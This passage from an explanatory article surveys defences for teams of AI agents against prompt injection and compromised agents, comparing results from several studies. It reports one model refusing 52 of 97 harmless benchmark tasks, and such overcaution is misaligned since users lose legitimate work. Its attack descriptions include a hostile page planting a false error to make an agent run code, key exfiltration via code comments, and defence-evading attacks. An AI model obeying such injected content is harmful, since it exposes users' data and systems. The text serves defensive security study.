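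The multi-CaMeL defence splits each request to another agent into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter doesn't allow the instruction to depend on any tool's output, and the variables keep their record of where the data came from. For the rainfall request, the code agent would receive an instruction to average the figures provided, along with the page's text in a variable that the agent's planning model can't read.

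To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, the collection of office-type tasks that NIST used for its tests of single agents. They divided the tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks for each model and setting:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
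| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** | **0.0%** |

The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is only about nine attacks, but all of them used boundary laundering, so the weakness is real. An attack aimed at it would probably succeed more often than these general-purpose attacks did. The two 2026 models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted almost every attack without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's 0% as general robustness, because attacks adapted to the model might still work.

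Multi-CaMeL protects the choice of actions but not the truth of the data, so a page with false rainfall figures would still produce a false average. The developer has to add rules about who may receive what to stop a planned email from carrying private data to the wrong person. The tests included no such rules. The design also needs a clear boundary between a superior and a subordinate, which a group chat with a shared history doesn't have. The interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, for example when outside data determines whether the program changes a variable.

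### Detectors and task reminders

An and colleagues tested defences on their benchmark, in which one compromised agent works against the rest of the team. These are the results for the AutoGen pair on programming tasks. They don't say which backbone model they used for this comparison, but all the models in the study date from 2024.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks solved | Hijacking succeeded | Disruption succeeded | Exfiltration succeeded |
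|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 93% | 96% | 54% |
| Detector | 46% | 96% | 100% | 37% |
| Delimiters | 56% | 96% | 97% | 44% |
| Task reminders | 67% | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| G-Safeguard | 40% | 67% | 96% | 34% |
| AGrail | 32% | 36% | 96% | 29% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 52% | 8% | 83% | 0.2% |

The detector is a small language model trained to recognise prompt injections. An and colleagues say it does badly because a compromised agent doesn't write like someone trying to trick a model. Its messages exploit the trust between agents and can look just like normal teamwork. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that MetaGPT solved from 58% to 26%, presumably because it flagged harmless messages.

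*Environment Steering* (2026) found a similar problem with nine existing defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark that isn't specific to teams of agents. With the model Qwen3 235B, six defences, including CaMeL and two detectors, stopped most attacks but also blocked many ordinary tasks. The other three (delimiters, repeated prompts and another detector) preserved ordinary work but stopped few attacks. The paper's own method checks the flow of data against rules and tells the agent which rule it broke. With this method, the agent solved 61% of tasks and no attacks succeeded.

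Task reminders repeat the user's request after other text, so that the model returns to it. They lowered AutoGen's hijacking rate from 93% to 80% but raised its exfiltration rate from 54% to 60%. An and colleagues explain that exfiltration attacks usually present the theft as part of the legitimate task, for example by requiring the requested code to include the user's access key in a comment. Repeating the task then strengthens the link between the task and the theft, and later agents pass both on.

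This explanation is plausible, but the increase itself is uncertain. The exfiltration rates fit a set of 150 cases run three times. With 150 independent cases, a six-point difference has a margin of about ±11 points. The effect also varied between teams:

| Team | Hijacking, without and with reminders | Disruption | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen pair | 93% → 80% | 96% → 79% | 54% → 60% |
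| AgentVerse | 50% → 33% | 60% → 60% | 62% → 58% |
| MetaGPT | 79% → 10% | 80% → 0% | 60% → 72% |

MetaGPT's 11-point rise in exfiltration is better evidence for the explanation, but AgentVerse's small fall is evidence against it. Reminders also worked very well against hijacking and disruption in MetaGPT, though performance on ordinary tasks fell by seven points. They are easy enough to add that developers can test them on their own teams, as long as the test includes data theft.

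### Guards that stop the team from working

AGrail adds an agent that checks whether the others' actions are safe. G-Safeguard represents the messages between agents as a graph, looks for suspicious agents and cuts their connections. Both lowered AutoGen's hijacking rate but also prevented much of its ordinary work.

A defence that made runs fail at random would lower the attack rate too. If it stopped attacks and ordinary tasks in the same proportion, the remaining attack success rate would be

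$$\text{undefended attack rate} \times \frac{\text{ordinary tasks solved with the defence}}{\text{ordinary tasks solved without it}}$$

For hijacking under G-Safeguard, that gives

$$93\% \times \frac{40}{58} \approx 64\%$$

and the measured rate was 67%. For exfiltration, it gives 37%, compared with a measured 34%. On this team, G-Safeguard did about as well as a switch that turned the agents off at random. AGrail did better than that against hijacking, at 36% when random failures would leave just over 50%, but no better against exfiltration. The comparison is rough, because the figures for ordinary work seem to come from only 30 tasks.

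G-Safeguard performed much better in a different setting, cutting the success rate of attacks through tools from 67.5% to 13.1% in tests on GPT-4o mini reported in *INFA-Guard*. An and colleagues say G-Safeguard's designers assumed a team of identical agents that decide by majority vote, whereas the agents in An's teams have different roles and produce an answer together. The 13.1% figure may therefore not hold for teams like AutoGen's or MetaGPT's.

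### Keeping only what the task needs

ACI-Sentinel, An and colleagues' own defence, uses a model to compare each agent's output with the user's request after every turn. The model keeps the relevant passages word for word and deletes the rest, without trying to decide whether a message is malicious. If a web agent's report on the rainfall page contained an order to open the user's calendar, the model should delete the order because it has nothing to do with rainfall.

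The defence reduced hijacking of the AutoGen pair to 8% and exfiltration to almost nothing. If it had only made the team fail at random, hijacking would have been about 84%, so it does more than break the team. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by only six points for the AutoGen pair, but by 13 points in MetaGPT.

Disruption still succeeded 83% of the time in AutoGen, and its success rate in AgentVerse rose from 60% to 74%. Relevance is a poor test for this kind of attack, since a wrong answer to the user's question is just as relevant as a correct one. The false error on the rainfall page, which the benchmark doesn't include, might get through for the same reason, since a report that the figures won't load, with a way to fix the problem, is relevant to the request.

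The 8% also comes from attacks that weren't adapted to ACI-Sentinel. When An and colleagues adapted them, hijacking succeeded in 37% of runs against AutoGen. That is still well below the undefended rate, but An and colleagues also designed the defence, and an outside team might find stronger attacks.

### Several agents for the same job

A team can have several agents do the same subtask and compare their answers, rather than judge one agent's message. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) present SecMAS, which converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measures how similar the answers are, and chooses the one that best agrees with a sufficiently large group of the others. Attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against older ways of combining answers, while SecMAS withstood every attack they tried, including versions adapted to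 it. Without an attack, it performed about as well as the older methods.

SecMAS depends on most agents in each group being honest, and the developer has to pay for several agents instead of one. If an attacker independently corrupts each agent with a probability of 10%, the chance of a corrupt majority among three is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

It is reasonable to assume the agents are independent if they come from different suppliers, but not in the case of the rainfall page, because every agent in the group would open the same page and could report the same false error. If they all did, SecMAS would choose that error as the most consistent answer.

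Larger teams and more stubborn agents are also harder for one malicious agent to sway, but Abedini and colleagues point out that extra agents take a lot of computation and stubborn ones find it harder to reach agreement. The researchers therefore prefer to adjust how much the agents trust one another during the discussion. They report that, with well-chosen settings, this also helps against attackers who adapt to it.

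### Separating rights and delaying dangerous actions

Trail of Bits recommends designing a team as if any agent in it might be compromised. An agent with powerful tools shouldn't trust the output of one with weaker tools until something has checked it. A team shouldn't be able to send data out while it is handling untrusted content. Where possible, an agent's memory should accept only values from a fixed list, such as "Celsius" or "Fahrenheit" for a temperature setting. Such a list would have blocked the false preference in the pajaMAS demonstrations, which was a free-text instruction.

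Trail of Bits says these checks belong in the software that coordinates the agents, because an attacker can manipulate an agent into lying about whether something is safe. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agent teams, adds that protecting one agent or one message achieves little if the attacker can get the same result by another route. For example, a developer who removes the code agent's access to the terminal also has to check whether the web agent can start programs.

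How much permission checks cost seems to depend on the model. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) compared teams with and without a check on each action's authorisation:

| Model | Change in runs that ended in a violation | Change in useful completion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −56 points (95% interval: −84 to −28) | −28 points (−47 to −9) |
| Claude | None; no attack succeeded either way | From 43 to 44 of 64 runs |

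The checks prevented many violations with Qwen, but they also prevented a lot of useful work. There were no violations to prevent with Claude, so that result shows that the checks can run with almost no loss of useful work, but not that they helped. The Qwen comparison is exploratory, and the researchers chose that model because some attacks had succeeded against it in a pilot.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) delays dangerous actions until the system can examine the whole job. It attaches risk labels to a request, such as "reads sensitive data" or "sends something outside", and copies them to each subtask and message. Agents can carry out harmless or reversible steps immediately. Emails to outsiders, destructive changes and commands with special privileges wait until the end, when fixed rules check the full sequence of steps. If one agent read a password, another reworded it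 and a third wants to email it, the rules block the email, even though each step looked acceptable on its own.

Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 95% to about 91%. With GuardAgent, an existing defence that adds a guard model, 27.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 86.5% of ordinary tasks. SafeFlow added 3.7 model calls and about nine seconds to each harmful job. When Dai and colleagues wrapped the harmful requests in jailbreaks, the attack success rate rose to between 19% and 32%.

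Most of these attacks are harmful requests that a team splits into innocent-looking parts, so the results don't show how well SafeFlow handles a false error from a supposedly honest web agent. Its rules allow a privileged command if the task needs it and the target is authorised, and the false error misrepresents what the task needs. Another rule blocks actions when untrusted content reaches the planner. This could catch the attack, but an orchestrator has to read reports about outside content, so the labelling model would have to distinguish a report from an attempt to take control.

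### Fixing the sequence in advance

Some defences use a model to check whether each message fits the user's goal, but researchers have evaded such checks. Jha and colleagues therefore propose ControlValve, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes in two stages. Before the work starts, a language model that has seen only trusted information draws up a graph of which agents may call which and writes a rule for each permitted call. Then, as the team works, a program checks every call against the graph, and a model judges whether the call obeys its rule.

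Two requests show what the graph can and can't do:

| Request | Permitted sequence | Would the graph stop the false error? |
|---|---|---|
| "What is in this attachment?" | Orchestrator → file agent → orchestrator | Yes, because the code agent isn't in the sequence |
| "Average the rainfall figures on this page" | Orchestrator → web agent → orchestrator → code agent → orchestrator | No, because the attack uses the same sequence |

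For the second request, the protection depends on the rule for calling the code agent. A rule that allows only arithmetic on the reported figures would block the attacker's program, but one that allows any code needed to obtain the average might not. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* identifies loose rules as ControlValve's main weakness. Once the model has written a loose rule, that rule stays in force for the whole task.

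The main objection to fixed sequences is that they remove the flexibility people build teams for. Suppose the rainfall page carries a genuine notice that the figures have moved to the archive. An ordinary orchestrator would send the web agent there. A team whose permitted sequence includes only one visit would have to stop or ask for a new plan based on the notice, which would let the page influence the plan again. Jha and colleagues themselves argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in these teams.

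Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the cost of this restriction on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four specialist agents work on industrial maintenance and similar tasks. Multi-CaMeL also fixes the plan before the team sees any data. These are the losses in task success without an attack:

| | Average of five models | Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
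| Further loss from multi-CaMeL | 3.2 points | 0.85 points |
| **Total** | **24.8 points** | **14.25 points** |

Tracking provenance between agents therefore adds little overhead once the agents have fixed plans. Most of the failures happened because the team learned something during the task that required a step its program didn't include. In the other failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and its superior's program continued without detecting the substitution.

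The total loss was smaller for the strongest models, which can anticipate more of what might happen. But those models also resisted nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo tests without CaMeL, so its measured benefit was smaller too. Whether losing 14 points is worthwhile depends on how well these models would resist attackers who adapt, and on what the team could damage. It would be a lot to give up for a team that summarises public web pages, but probably reasonable for one with access to a company's payments.

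A model's own caution can also make it less useful. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

### Human approval

Trail of Bits also recommends having a person approve important actions. None of these studies measured how often a reviewer would catch a hijacking, but some earlier cases suggest approval can easily fail. The developer in the forged-comment attack by Choi and colleagues approved the harmful command, and the reviewer of a Magentic-One plan doesn't see the orchestrator's individual instructions.

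A useful approval request would show the exact command, its source, and the agent's reason for running it. Trail of Bits suggests attaching the source to each input and adding to that record as the input moves through the team. The person approving the command would then see that the supposed repair program came from the rainfall page. Asking only before irreversible actions, which SafeFlow holds back, would also reduce the number of requests.

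Trail of Bits first asks developers whether they need a team of agents at all. The rainfall request doesn't need one. An ordinary program can download the page, a model without tools can pick out the twelve figures, and the program can average them. A hostile page could still cause a wrong answer, but there would be no agent to run the attacker's code.
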